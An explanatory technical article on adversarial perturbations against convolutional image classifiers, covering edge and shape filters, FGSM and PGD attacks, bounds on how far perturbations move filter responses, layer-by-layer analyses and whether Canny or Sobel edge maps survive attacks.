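# Edge and Shape Features under Adversarial Attack, and What Layer-by-Layer Visualisation Shows about Classifier Failures

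## What are edge features, shape features and adversarial perturbations?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "ostrich". One long-standing design is the convolutional neural network (CNN), a stack of layers, each computing new numbers from the output of the layer below. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture, chosen by optimisation to make the classifier err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, an early and influential CNN, labelled correctly, and altered the pixels so slightly that the original and altered photographs look alike. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in their illustration an ostrich. Theorists still study how general this weakness is, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small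 Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Adversarial perturbations are hard to reconcile with a popular account of CNNs, in which the first layers detect edges, later layers join the edges into shapes, and the last layers recognise the object. A perturbation too faint for a person to see can make a network misclassify a panda even though the panda's outline is intact. The perturbation must disrupt the edge information inside the network, introduce errors in later layers, or both.

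### From pixels to activation maps

A convolutional layer works with small grids of weights called filters, or kernels. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the operation: the filter slides across the image, and at each position the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. Written out, the response at row i and column j is

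a(i, j) = b + Σ w(u, v, c) · x(i+u, j+v, c)

where x is the image, w the filter, b a constant called the bias, and the sum runs over the filter's rows u, columns v and colour channels c.

Desai and Li (2025) give the sizes for a small case in the university lecture *Neural networks and CNN*. The image is 32 pixels square with three colour channels, and the filter is 5 pixels square and three channels deep, so each response is a sum of 75 products plus the bias. The filter fits in 28 positions along each side (32 − 5 + 1), which gives a 28 × 28 grid of responses called the filter's activation map. Six filters give six maps, and the next layer takes the stack as input, like an image with six channels. Because the layer uses the same weights at every position, a filter responds to its pattern anywhere in the image.

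Networks usually apply a rectifier (ReLU) and pooling between convolutions. The rectifier sets negative responses to zero. Pooling reduces each small window to a single value, such as the largest, which shrinks the map and makes exact position matter less. A unit's receptive field, the patch of the original image that can affect it, grows with depth. In the lecture's example, it is 5 × 5 pixels in the first layer and 9 × 9 after a second layer of 5 × 5 filters.

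### From edges to object parts

Suppose a 3 × 3 filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the response is zero. On a patch where brightness steps from 50 to 200 between the middle and right columns, the response is 3 × (200 − 50) = 450. This filter is a crude detector of vertical edges, and training produces smoother versions of it without anyone specifying them. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) describes blobs alongside oriented edges and bars in AlexNet's first layer. Other filters are colour detectors, which respond where one colour changes to another.

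The usual mathematical model for oriented filters is the Gabor filter, a striped wave that fades out towards its borders. The fit can be close. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) reports an average correlation of 92.61% between the 48 best-matching filters in one trained layer and the Gabor functions fitted to them. Because of that selection, and because a filtering stage added before the layer left it with only orientation-tuned filters, the figure is weak evidence about first layers in general.

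Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, found evidence against the idea that networks learn edge filters because recognising objects requires edges. They summarised a first layer by its energy profile, meaning how strongly its filters, taken together, respond to patterns ranging from coarse to fine. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, the profiles of one architecture trained from different random starts correlated at 0.99, and those of two different architectures at 0.87. Sensitivity peaked at intermediate detail. Yet deep networks classified almost as well when the researchers froze the first layer at its random starting values. Training on random labels, which no feature could help to predict, produced nearly the same profile, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.96 across three datasets.

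The proposed explanation rests on the statistics of photographs. Neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps, removes that redundancy. In a simplified linear network, the filters' sensitivity to a pattern approaches 1/λ, where λ is the strength of that pattern in the training patches. Engineers call this effect whitening, and real networks do it partially. The correlation between points ten pixels apart is above 0.5 for raw colour values and around 0.2 for learned first-layer responses. However, the energy profile cannot explain why individual filters look like oriented edges, because it stays the same if the filters are mixed together by a rotation. The experiments do show that a particular first-layer profile does not prove that the classifier depends on it.

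Later layers combine the early responses. This is best documented in InceptionV1, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its second layer adds together edge filters and their mirror images, so that a unit responds to an edge whichever side is dark. The third layer has units for lines, corners and tiny curves. Within two more stages, units respond to larger curves, small circles, fur, eyes and crude heads. *Curve Detectors*, by Cammarata and colleagues, examines ten curve units in detail. Each responds most strongly to arcs of one orientation and is largely indifferent to colour, brightness and texture, although tiny changes in an arc's orientation or curvature can change its response sharply.

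The hierarchy is less tidy than in textbooks, because many units in the same layers have no simple description. Networks can also find boundaries using cues other than brightness edges. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) documents units that respond where fine detail changes to coarse detail, as can happen where a sharp object meets a blurred background.

### Edges, responses, maps and shapes

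Much of the confusion about whether "edges survive" an attack comes from using the word "edge" for several things. An edge in the image is a place where brightness changes sharply, and it is defined by the pixels alone, without reference to a network.

The response of an edge filter is a signed number. *Convolutional Networks for Image Processing by Coupled Oscillator Arrays* (2014) shows this on a test photograph, where a change from bright to dark gives a positive value and a change from dark to bright gives a negative one. A rectifier then discards the negative values. The response also grows with contrast, and anything that partly matches the filter, including texture and noise, produces some response. A filter's response can therefore change even when the edge in the picture does not move.

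An edge map is an image that marks where brightness changes sharply. The Canny detector, a classical method, starts from the brightness gradient, as *Autoencoding sensory substitution* (2019) notes, and then applies thresholds to decide which pixels count as edges. A small disturbance may be too weak to cross a threshold, or it may push a borderline pixel over one. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) explicitly focuses on edge features that help recognition rather than on producing edge maps.

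An object's shape is the overall arrangement of its outline. A zebra's stripes contain many strong edges, but most of them are unrelated to its outline, which is roughly that of a horse. Some authors conflate edge filters with shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which sorts the 64 first-layer filters of several networks into types, describes the Gabor-like ones as extracting object contours directly. That seems to overstate what they do, since filters only a few pixels wide can register at most a fragment of a contour. For one of its own networks, the paper places the mechanism across the whole representation rather than in the first layer.

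### Budgets and attacks

Without a limit, an attack could replace the whole picture. The perturbation budget ε is the most any pixel may change. For a perturbation δ, this means ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ (the max norm) is the largest single change. A common budget is 8/255, or 8 of 255 brightness steps. Some papers write this as ε = 8.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the precision of the data as a reason to use the max norm. An 8-bit image can't record differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier shouldn't respond to them. Budgets used today are several times larger, and whether a person can see the change depends on the picture. With pixel values between 0 and 1, any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, yet one early paper reported 70% accuracy at 0.7. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues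 (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used that result to argue that the early paper's one-step test was unreliable.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that is large when a network with weights θ gives image x a low probability of its correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL states, for every pixel, how the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. FGSM takes only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

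x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Such small changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Adding ε·sign(w) to the input of a weighted sum w·x raises the sum by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with n, while the largest change to any pixel stays at ε. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 inputs, and all of them can be changed to shift the sum in the same direction. Random noise is not aligned with the weights in this way. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the digits were hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% correctly. Tailored changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

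Goodfellow and colleagues also blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and rejected it. It found that the clean image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along random ones. This result doesn't affect the arithmetic of the weighted sum, which is exact for a first-layer filter before its rectifier.

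Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single leap with repeated small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π clips any pixel that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. The attack recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow a curved loss surface. It often starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured, but did not prove, that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

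Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which change the image so that the classifier gives it any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label. The original ostrich attack was targeted. It had no fixed budget, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the classifier label x + r an ostrich while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Targeted attacks are more practical for studying the inside of a network because researchers know beforehand which false class to look for.

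### Defences and false security

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The main way to raise it is adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express it as a problem within a problem:

find θ to minimise the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

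The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images. At ε = 8, the same network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a better attack may lower, and it means little unless the attack is named. The same paper reports that networks trained on FGSM images at large budgets adapt to that one attack and have no resistance to PGD.

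Gradient masking is a related problem, in which a model looks robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial inputs that exist nearby. For example, a defence might round every pixel to a few brightness levels before classification. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient through it is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or craft the perturbation on another network and use it against the defended model.

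An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular model and defence. This matters for any system that processes images before they reach the classifier, including edge extractors, because their thresholds, like rounding, have zero gradient almost everywhere. If a researcher attacks the classifier alone and then passes the images through the extractor, the test shows whether those perturbations survive the extractor, but not whether an attacker could find new ones that fool the whole system.

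### Ways of examining a layer

The most direct way to look at what happens between the pixels and the label is to display the activation maps. Farhadi and Kusupati (2023), in *Visualizing and Understanding*, show one layer as 128 grey images, one per filter, each 13 × 13. Comparing the maps for a clean picture and its attacked version shows where the responses differ.

Feature visualisation generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit, which suggests what the unit detects. It starts from a blank image and follows the gradient of the unit's response with respect to the pixels, usually with a penalty that keeps the image from becoming noise. A targeted attack uses nearly the same method to make a classifier predict a chosen class.

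A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer. If it can predict the correct label, or a concept such as "striped", then that layer carries the information in an accessible form, though later layers may not use it. Activation patching tests whether they do. The experimenter runs the network on the attacked image, replaces chosen activations with those from a run on the clean image, and checks whether the network predicts the correct label again.

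The panda example raises two questions. The first is whether the early features, meaning edge responses and the curves built on them, survive a perturbation that a person cannot see. The second is whether examining the network layer by layer can show where it fails. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, trace the weakness to the early layers, while other studies place it in the last ones.

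## How far can a small perturbation move an edge filter?

Whether edge responses survive an attack is easiest to settle for a single filter, before its rectifier. Because the response is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, adding a perturbation δ to the image changes it by

Δa = Σ w(u, v, c) · δ(u, v, c)

where the sum runs over the pixels beneath the filter. No pixel may change by more than ε, so no term can be larger than ε·|w|, and the whole change obeys

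|Δa| ≤ ε · Σ |w(u, v, c)|

The response moves by at most the perturbation budget times the sum of the filter's absolute weights. An attacker reaches this limit with an FGSM step that uses the filter's response in place of the classifier's loss.

### A Sobel filter at 8/255

The Sobel filter is a classical edge detector with hand-chosen weights. The horizontal version has the rows (−1, 0, +1), (−2, 0, +2) and (−1, 0, +1). It responds to vertical edges, and its absolute weights sum to 8. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and each pixel can change by at most 8/255, the response can change by at most 8 × 8/255 ≈ 0.251.

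Whether 0.251 is large depends on how it compares with the response to a real edge. The weights on the right sum to 4, so an edge with contrast c (the size of the step in brightness) gives a response of 4c.

| Patch of the image | Clean response | Possible response under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Step edge, contrast 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.749 to 2.251 |
| Step edge, contrast 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.051 to 0.451 |
| Flat patch | 0 | −0.251 to 0.251 |

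The strong edge loses at most an eighth of its response, but the weak edge's response can fall to zero or change sign. On a flat patch, the perturbation can produce the same response as an edge of contrast 0.063 (0.251 / 4).

That contrast is 16 brightness steps, twice the budget, because the attacker can darken one side by 8 steps and brighten the other by 8. The same limit applies to learned filters whose weights sum to zero. A patch matches such a filter perfectly when its pixels are c/2 above a middle grey where the weights are positive and c/2 below it where they are negative. The response is then (c/2)·Σ|w|, and the attacker can cancel it if c is at most 2ε. Scaling up all the weights doesn't change this limit, because the response and the bound on the attacker's change to it grow by the same factor. An edge that fits the filter poorly gives a weaker response, so the attacker can cancel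 it even at a higher contrast.

The attacker can do less than the bound allows in pure white or pure black patches, because white pixels can only get darker and black pixels can only get brighter. A Sobel response there can move by at most 0.125.

An attack at 8/255 therefore cannot remove the first-layer response to the boundary between the panda's black and white fur, though it can remove or create responses to faint shading and fine texture.

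### Neighbouring positions need opposite changes

The bound holds for one position of the filter, but the filter slides across the image and reuses pixels. To raise the response at column 10 by the full amount, the attacker must darken column 9 and brighten column 11, but doing the same at column 12 requires darkening column 11. One perturbation therefore cannot raise the response by the full amount at every position.

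The conflict is severe if the attacker wants the response to rise everywhere. When the changes in response along a row are added up, all the pixels cancel except those at the two ends, so the total can't exceed 16ε however wide the image is. A row of 224 pixels has 222 filter positions, so the average rise is at most 0.0023, less than a hundredth of what the attacker can achieve at one position.

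However, the attacker can change the filter's response by the maximum amount at every position if some responses rise while others fall. For example, the attacker can add vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels, with two columns gaining ε and the next two losing ε. The Sobel response then rises by 8ε at half of the positions and falls by 8ε at the other half.

The effect of the stripes depends on the following layers. Averaging the signed responses would cancel the stripes, but a rectifier prevents this by removing the negative responses. On a flat grey patch, the stripes then leave a response of 0.251 at half the positions and an average of 0.125. Max pooling, which takes the largest value in each window, would pass on the full 0.251. The type of pooling matters in trained networks too. According to *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2025),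 larger activation maps help a network to resist perturbations when they come before average pooling, but not before max pooling.

The pixel changes that erase a weak edge conflict less than those needed to raise every response. A step between two columns produces a response at two neighbouring positions, and brightening the dark side while darkening the bright side lowers both. The difference in brightness has to reappear elsewhere, but the attacker can spread it over many columns. Turning a step of 0.05 into a ramp 50 columns wide reduces the Sobel response from 0.2 to 0.008 without changing any pixel by more than 0.025.

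Filters of different orientations also share pixels, so a perturbation that changes one filter's response as much as possible may not do the same for another. The bounds for a horizontal and a vertical Sobel filter at the same point add up to 16ε, but one perturbation can raise the two responses by only 12ε in total. Applying the single-filter bound to every filter in a bank therefore overstates how much an attacker can change their responses at once.

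### How small changes add up

A unit in a later layer combines many responses. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and an attack shifts every input up or down by 0.01. If each shift has the same sign as its weight, the unit's weighted sum rises by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0. If the signs are random, most of the products cancel and the sum typically changes by √1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.03.

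The alignment doesn't have to be perfect. If the signs match at 55% of the inputs instead of 50%, the unit moves by 0.1 on average, three times the typical effect of random signs.

This arithmetic explains how edge responses can look intact while a later unit's response changes a great deal. If an activation map shows responses from 0 to 2.0 in 256 shades of grey, a shift of 0.01 is about one shade. No one would notice it, even if it occurred in every map that the unit takes as input.

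The advantage of aligned over random changes grows with the number of inputs. For the Sobel filter, which uses only six pixels, random changes of size ε typically move the response by 0.109, and the worst case of 0.251 is only about 2.3 times as large. For n weights of equal size, the ratio between the aligned and the random effect is √n. Fawzi and Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived a similar rule for linear classifiers, which tolerate more random noise than adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of inputs.

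An attacker can change a deep unit's inputs only by changing pixels. But the gradient depends on every layer, so an attacker using FGSM or PGD can find pixel changes whose effects add up where they matter to the final decision and cancel elsewhere.

### Measuring the change from layer to layer

In an early attempt to find where a network is unstable, Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could stretch a perturbation. They measured size by Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a convolutional layer, they used a Fourier transform to find the pattern that its filters magnify most. For a Sobel filter, that pattern is the four-pixel stripes, which the filter magnifies by a factor of 8.

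The table below lists their upper bounds for AlexNet. The middle columns, derived from the layer sizes they give, show how many inputs each unit has and how far an aligned change could exceed a random one.

| AlexNet layer | Inputs per unit | Aligned effect over random effect, at most | Upper bound on stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 363 | 19 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 2,400 | 49 | 10 |
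| Convolution 3 | 2,304 | 48 | 7 |
| Convolution 4 | 3,456 | 59 | 7.5 |
| Convolution 5 | 3,456 | 59 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 9,216 | 96 | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 64 | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 | 64 | 4 |

Multiplying the eight bounds gives about 790,000, without counting AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers, which can add to the stretching. A real perturbation is unlikely to grow by anywhere near this factor, because it would have to leave each layer in exactly the pattern that the next one magnifies most, and the rectifiers would have to let all of it through. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that instability can begin in the first convolutional layer, but warned that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds would rule them out.

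These numbers also do not show which layer is weakest. In a network with rectifiers, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the output unchanged, but it raises the earlier layer's bound tenfold and lowers the later layer's bound tenfold.

A relative measure avoids this problem. The perturbation-to-signal ratio divides the size of the change in a layer's output by the size of its clean output:

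PSRₗ = ‖fₗ(x + δ) − fₗ(x)‖ / ‖fₗ(x)‖

Here fₗ(x) is the output of layer l for image x. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, introduced the name and used the ratio to compare natural training (on clean images only) with adversarial training. They attacked two standard CNNs, ResNet and VGG, on CIFAR-10 using PGD at 8/255.

In the naturally trained network, the ratio grew sharply as the perturbation passed through the layers. Adversarial training limited this growth. The gap between the two networks widened quickly in the early layers and more slowly in the later ones. Bakiskan and colleagues infer that a perturbation must shrink early or it will grow out of control, and they support this with experiments in which they trained only part of a network adversarially. They ran each experiment once, so there are no error bars. They also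 looked for differences in the weights and activation patterns that might explain the effect, but found no clear rule that held for both designs.

Edges can remain even when the ratio is high. For example, suppose an image is 100 pixels wide and its brightness steps from 0.25 to 0.75 in the middle. Adding the four-pixel stripes at 8/255 gives a ratio of 0.056 in the pixels and 0.88 in the Sobel responses, almost sixteen times as high, but changes the response at the edge by only an eighth. The ratio rises mostly because the filter doesn't respond to average brightness, which accounts for much of the clean image's magnitude, and because the stripes produce responses where the clean image had none.

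A threshold can reverse much of this increase. With a bias of −0.3 and a rectifier, the filter would no longer respond to the stripes on flat patches, and the ratio would drop to about 0.15. But the filter would also miss every real edge with a contrast below 0.075. Making a network resist small perturbations can therefore make it less sensitive to faint detail.

### Why size alone does not predict an error

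The size of a perturbation in the pixels can be a poor predictor of its effect on the label, as an earlier experiment shows. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained networks to clean up attacked photographs before passing them to Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier. Without cleaning, the classifier labelled 14.4% of the images correctly when the attacks had a budget of 16/255.

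One of the cleaning networks, a U-net, removed about 62% of the pixel error on these images, but accuracy fell slightly, to 13.8%. A cruder network left more than twice as much pixel error as the U-net but raised accuracy to 36.7%. On clean photographs, the cruder network cut accuracy from 76.7% to 58.3%, while the U-net cut it only to 75.3%.

Liao and colleagues compared unperturbed images with cleaned-up ones layer by layer, using a ratio of the same form as the perturbation-to-signal ratio. They attributed the U-net's failure to an "error amplification effect", in which successive layers magnify whatever perturbation remains. Alignment could plausibly explain the difference between the two networks. The U-net may have shrunk the perturbation without changing its pattern much, whereas the cruder network may have broken up the pattern along with some of the picture.

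They solved this by training the U-net to restore the classifier's high-level responses instead of the pixels. The attacks in these tests targeted only Inception V3 and were made without knowledge of the cleaning network, so the accuracies do not measure how well the two together would resist an adaptive attack.

A large change deep in the network can also occur without causing an error. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, studied attacks that alter a single pixel by any amount. The budget ε does not limit such attacks, so the filter bound takes a different form. If one pixel changes by the full range from 0 to 1, a Sobel response can move by 2.0, which equals the response to a step edge of contrast 0.5. But the change affects the response at only six filter positions.

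Vargas and Su tracked how an attack changed the activations in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they subtracted the attacked image's activation maps from the clean image's, then made a "propagation map" by taking either the largest or the average difference across the filters at each position. In a successful attack, the change started as a small spot and spread as the receptive fields grew, until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. The largest differences rose and fell across layers, while the average difference stayed roughly constant.

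In one failed attack, a changed pixel had a strong and widespread effect on the last layer, but the network still recognised an airplane, and its confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. In another, the change almost disappeared before the last layer. Of 1,000 attempts, 318 succeeded, and the average difference per layer did not distinguish them from the 682 that failed. Failed attacks tended to change pixels further from the centre of the image. One weakness of the method is that its printed formulas use signed differences, so increases and decreases can cancel in the averaged maps.

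The success of an attack depended heavily on which pixel was changed. When Vargas and Su moved a successful change to a random pixel, it fooled the ResNet only 3.1% of the time, compared with 31.3% when they moved it to one of the eight neighbouring pixels. The rates for LeNet, a much older and smaller CNN, were similar, at 4.9% and 33.1%. Vargas and Su concluded that the weakness lies in certain receptive fields, not in individual pixels or neurons. This is plausible because neighbouring pixels feed mostly the same units, but the test cannot show which layer's receptive fields matter.

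### What theory predicts for random networks

Recent theoretical work studies how small a perturbation can change a classifier's answer. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which returns one label if the weighted sum w·x is positive and the other if it is negative. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that the shortest change to x that brings this sum to zero has length |w·x| / ‖w‖. If the weights are unrelated to the image, most of the products in w·x cancel, and the size of the sum is typically about ‖w‖·‖x‖ / √d, where d is the number of input values. A perturbation of length about ‖x‖ / √d is then enough to change the label.

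Suppose an image has 150,528 inputs, all close to 0.5. Its Euclidean length is about 194, and a change of length 0.5 is typically enough for an adversarial attack. If that change is spread evenly, each input moves by about a third of one brightness step.

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same scaling in experiments with untrained networks. For each input dimension d, the experiments covered 200 random networks, each attacked at ten points. In a simple convolutional network, the median distance to an adversarial example, relative to the norm of the input, shrank in proportion to 1/√d.

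Proofs for convolutional networks came later. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that a random first convolutional layer can be enough for adversarial examples to exist, whatever layers follow, if the activation function is of a suitable type, such as a sigmoid. The proof does not show how to find these examples, and the distance it guarantees is not the smallest possible.

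Daniely and Mehalel improve on both points in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They consider a network that chooses between two labels by the sign of its output, and prove that a single gradient step flips the sign with probability at least 0.95. The step is about ‖x‖ / √d long when most pixel values are well away from zero.

Their argument has three parts, each of which holds with high probability:

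- The clean output is no larger than some constant a.
- The gradient of the output at the clean image has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by no more than C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays above 2C/3 throughout this region. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which takes it past zero. Neither a nor C grows with the size of the image, but the image's length does, so the perturbation becomes smaller relative to the image as images get larger.

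To prove the third part, Daniely and Mehalel show that a random convolutional layer can stretch a perturbation by at most a constant factor. An attack can therefore succeed without the perturbation growing explosively from layer to layer. In their model, the terms in the final weighted sum of the clean signal mostly cancel, so a modest perturbation whose effects align can outweigh what is left.

The theorem applies to networks with random Gaussian weights, before any training, although the title refers to "most" networks. It also requires a fixed number of layers, a limit on how much the layers widen, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the standard rectifier. The number of channels, including input channels, must grow with the logarithm of the number of positions in the image. Colour photographs have three channels at any size, so they violate this condition as they get larger.

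Training may also undermine the third part of the argument, which assumes that the gradient is nearly constant around the image. That assumption is doubtful because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reports bends along the attack direction.

### The feature-compression theory

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, argue that a network that fits its training data perfectly is fragile because it bases its decision on a small part of the information that separates the classes. They call this feature compression. It differs from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The idea of feature compression goes back to *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), which pointed out that a typical digit classifier reduces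 784 pixels to 10 outputs.

Their first theorem concerns d training points, each a list of d random Gaussian numbers with its own label. Any two points are at least about √(2d) apart. A classifier that picks the label of the nearest training point can therefore tolerate a perturbation of about half that distance, which is about 71 when d = 10,000.

Now suppose a linear network outputs exactly 1 for the correct label and 0 for all the others. To output 0 for the other d − 1 points, the unit for a given label can respond only to the one direction orthogonal to all of them. The unit's own training point has a length of about √d, or 100 in this example, but its component along that direction is typically about 1. An attacker can replace the correct label with a wrong one by changing only this component and one other. The perturbation needed stays roughly constant as d grows, so the network's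 tolerance is smaller than that of the nearest-point classifier by a factor of order √d.

Another theorem gives the same gap for linear networks with 2ᵈ training points and only two labels. For non-linear networks, Gao and colleagues use an approximation based on the angle θ between the gradient and the straight line from an image to the nearest example of another class. If the gradient has a similar length throughout, an attacker who follows it needs to travel only |cos θ| times the straight-line distance, so the network is fragile when θ is close to 90 degrees.

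The theory fits small linear networks well. With 12 inputs, 20 of 50 training runs reached perfect accuracy, and 18 of these learned weights close to those the theory assumes. On average, those 18 tolerated 0.36 of the perturbation that the nearest-point classifier could tolerate, compared with the 0.33 that the theory predicted.

There is less evidence from image classifiers. For a small CNN trained on handwritten digits, Gao and colleagues erased part of each of five 7s until the network classified it as a 1, and took half the distance between the two versions as the ideal tolerance. The attacks needed between 25% and 82% of that distance. Predictions that followed the gradient along the whole path were close for four digits, but for the fifth they gave 35% instead of 82%. Predictions from the angle at the original image alone were poor, at between 22% and 33% for all five.

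They also attacked four photographs of English springer spaniels until Inception-ResNet-v2, an ImageNet classifier, labelled them as Afghan hounds. Judging by the published lengths, the perturbations were about 6% to 7% of half the distance to the nearest Afghan hound photograph. The predicted percentages ranged from 3.5% to 8.1%, and the worst was off by a factor of two. Half the pixel distance between two photographs is also a questionable ideal, since much of it comes from differences in background, pose and lighting that are unrelated to breed.

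*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, by Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, uses "compression" in another sense, for networks that need few active neurons or have weights that a simpler matrix can approximate. It also links compression to a small number of highly sensitive directions. In both accounts, a network is fragile when its decision depends on few directions, but neither isolates edge filters as the cause. The claim of a single root cause goes beyond what tests on five digits and four dogs can support. A student abstract by Gao's team has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

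## Do edge maps survive an attack?

A small perturbation can change a filter's response only by a limited amount, so strong edges should survive an attack at 8/255. Several researchers have built defences on this assumption. The evidence comes from three kinds of experiment. Some researchers extract edges from an image altered to fool an ordinary classifier. Others attack a classifier that takes edges as its input, and others attack the edge detector itself. The attacker has a different aim in each case, so the results differ.

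### How Sobel and Canny detectors work

Sobel detection applies two filters to a grey version of the image, one for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges. It combines their responses at each pixel, gₓ and gᵧ, into a single strength, usually √(gₓ² + gᵧ²). In the resulting grey edge map, stronger edges are brighter. Even a tiny change in either response changes the map.

The Canny detector adds steps that turn this picture into thin black-and-white lines:

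1. It blurs the grey image slightly to suppress noise.
2. It computes the strength and direction of the brightness gradient at each pixel, usually with Sobel filters.
3. It thins each edge by keeping only the pixels whose strength is a local maximum across the edge.
4. It applies two thresholds. Pixels above the upper one count as edges, and pixels below the lower one do not. A pixel between the two counts only if a chain of other such pixels connects it to one above the upper threshold. This last rule is called hysteresis.

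The thresholds largely determine what an attack can do. *The Shape of Events* gives one set of working values for brightness from 0 to 255: a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel, a lower threshold of 89 and an upper threshold of 230. After this blur, a vertical edge with a contrast of c brightness steps has a strength of about 2.56c, so it needs a contrast of about 90 steps to pass the upper threshold.

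At 8/255, an attacker can change either filter's response by at most 41. An edge with a contrast above about 106 steps stays over the upper threshold whatever the attacker does, and the border between a panda's black and white fur normally has much more contrast than that. On a flat patch, the limits for the two filters add up to only 82, which is below the lower threshold, so the attacker can't create a new edge there. At 64/255, the limit for one filter rises to 328, and new edges can appear on flat patches.

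Edges close to a threshold are easier to change. Suppose a contour is 60 pixels long, with one pixel at strength 240 and the rest at 200. Only the pixel at 240 passes the upper threshold, and the edge detector keeps the others because they connect to it. Changing the brightness around that pixel by 3 steps can lower its strength to about 225, which is below the threshold, and the whole contour then disappears from the map.

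### Edges taken from images that fool an ordinary classifier

*Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Borji, 2020) claims that edge maps are almost invariant to attack. Borji attacked a photograph of a giant panda to fool ResNet152, a deep ImageNet classifier, using FGSM, forty steps of PGD and two attacks that search for very small perturbations. He then ran a Canny edge detector on the results. The Canny maps look almost intact at small perturbation budgets, and better preserved after PGD than after FGSM. Sobel maps of the same images also look nearly unchanged.

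Borji's evidence consists of pictures, without a count of how many edge pixels disappeared, appeared or moved, and most of the comparison uses a single animal with a bold outline. The pictures are consistent with the arithmetic above, but they can't show how often edges survive in cluttered scenes or at low contrast.

Borji's study tests only indirectly whether edge maps survive an attack. Borji trained classifiers on edge maps of clean images, then tested them on edge maps extracted from attacked images. The attacks did not calculate gradients through the edge detector. If the attacks did not change the edge maps, accuracy would not fall. The table gives the results for PGD with forty steps, next to the accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained on the images.

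| Dataset | Image classifier, clean | Image classifier, 8/255 | Edge classifier, clean | Edge classifier, 8/255 | Edge classifier, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.3% | 94.4% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| Dogs and cats | 86.3% | 0.0% | 81.4% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
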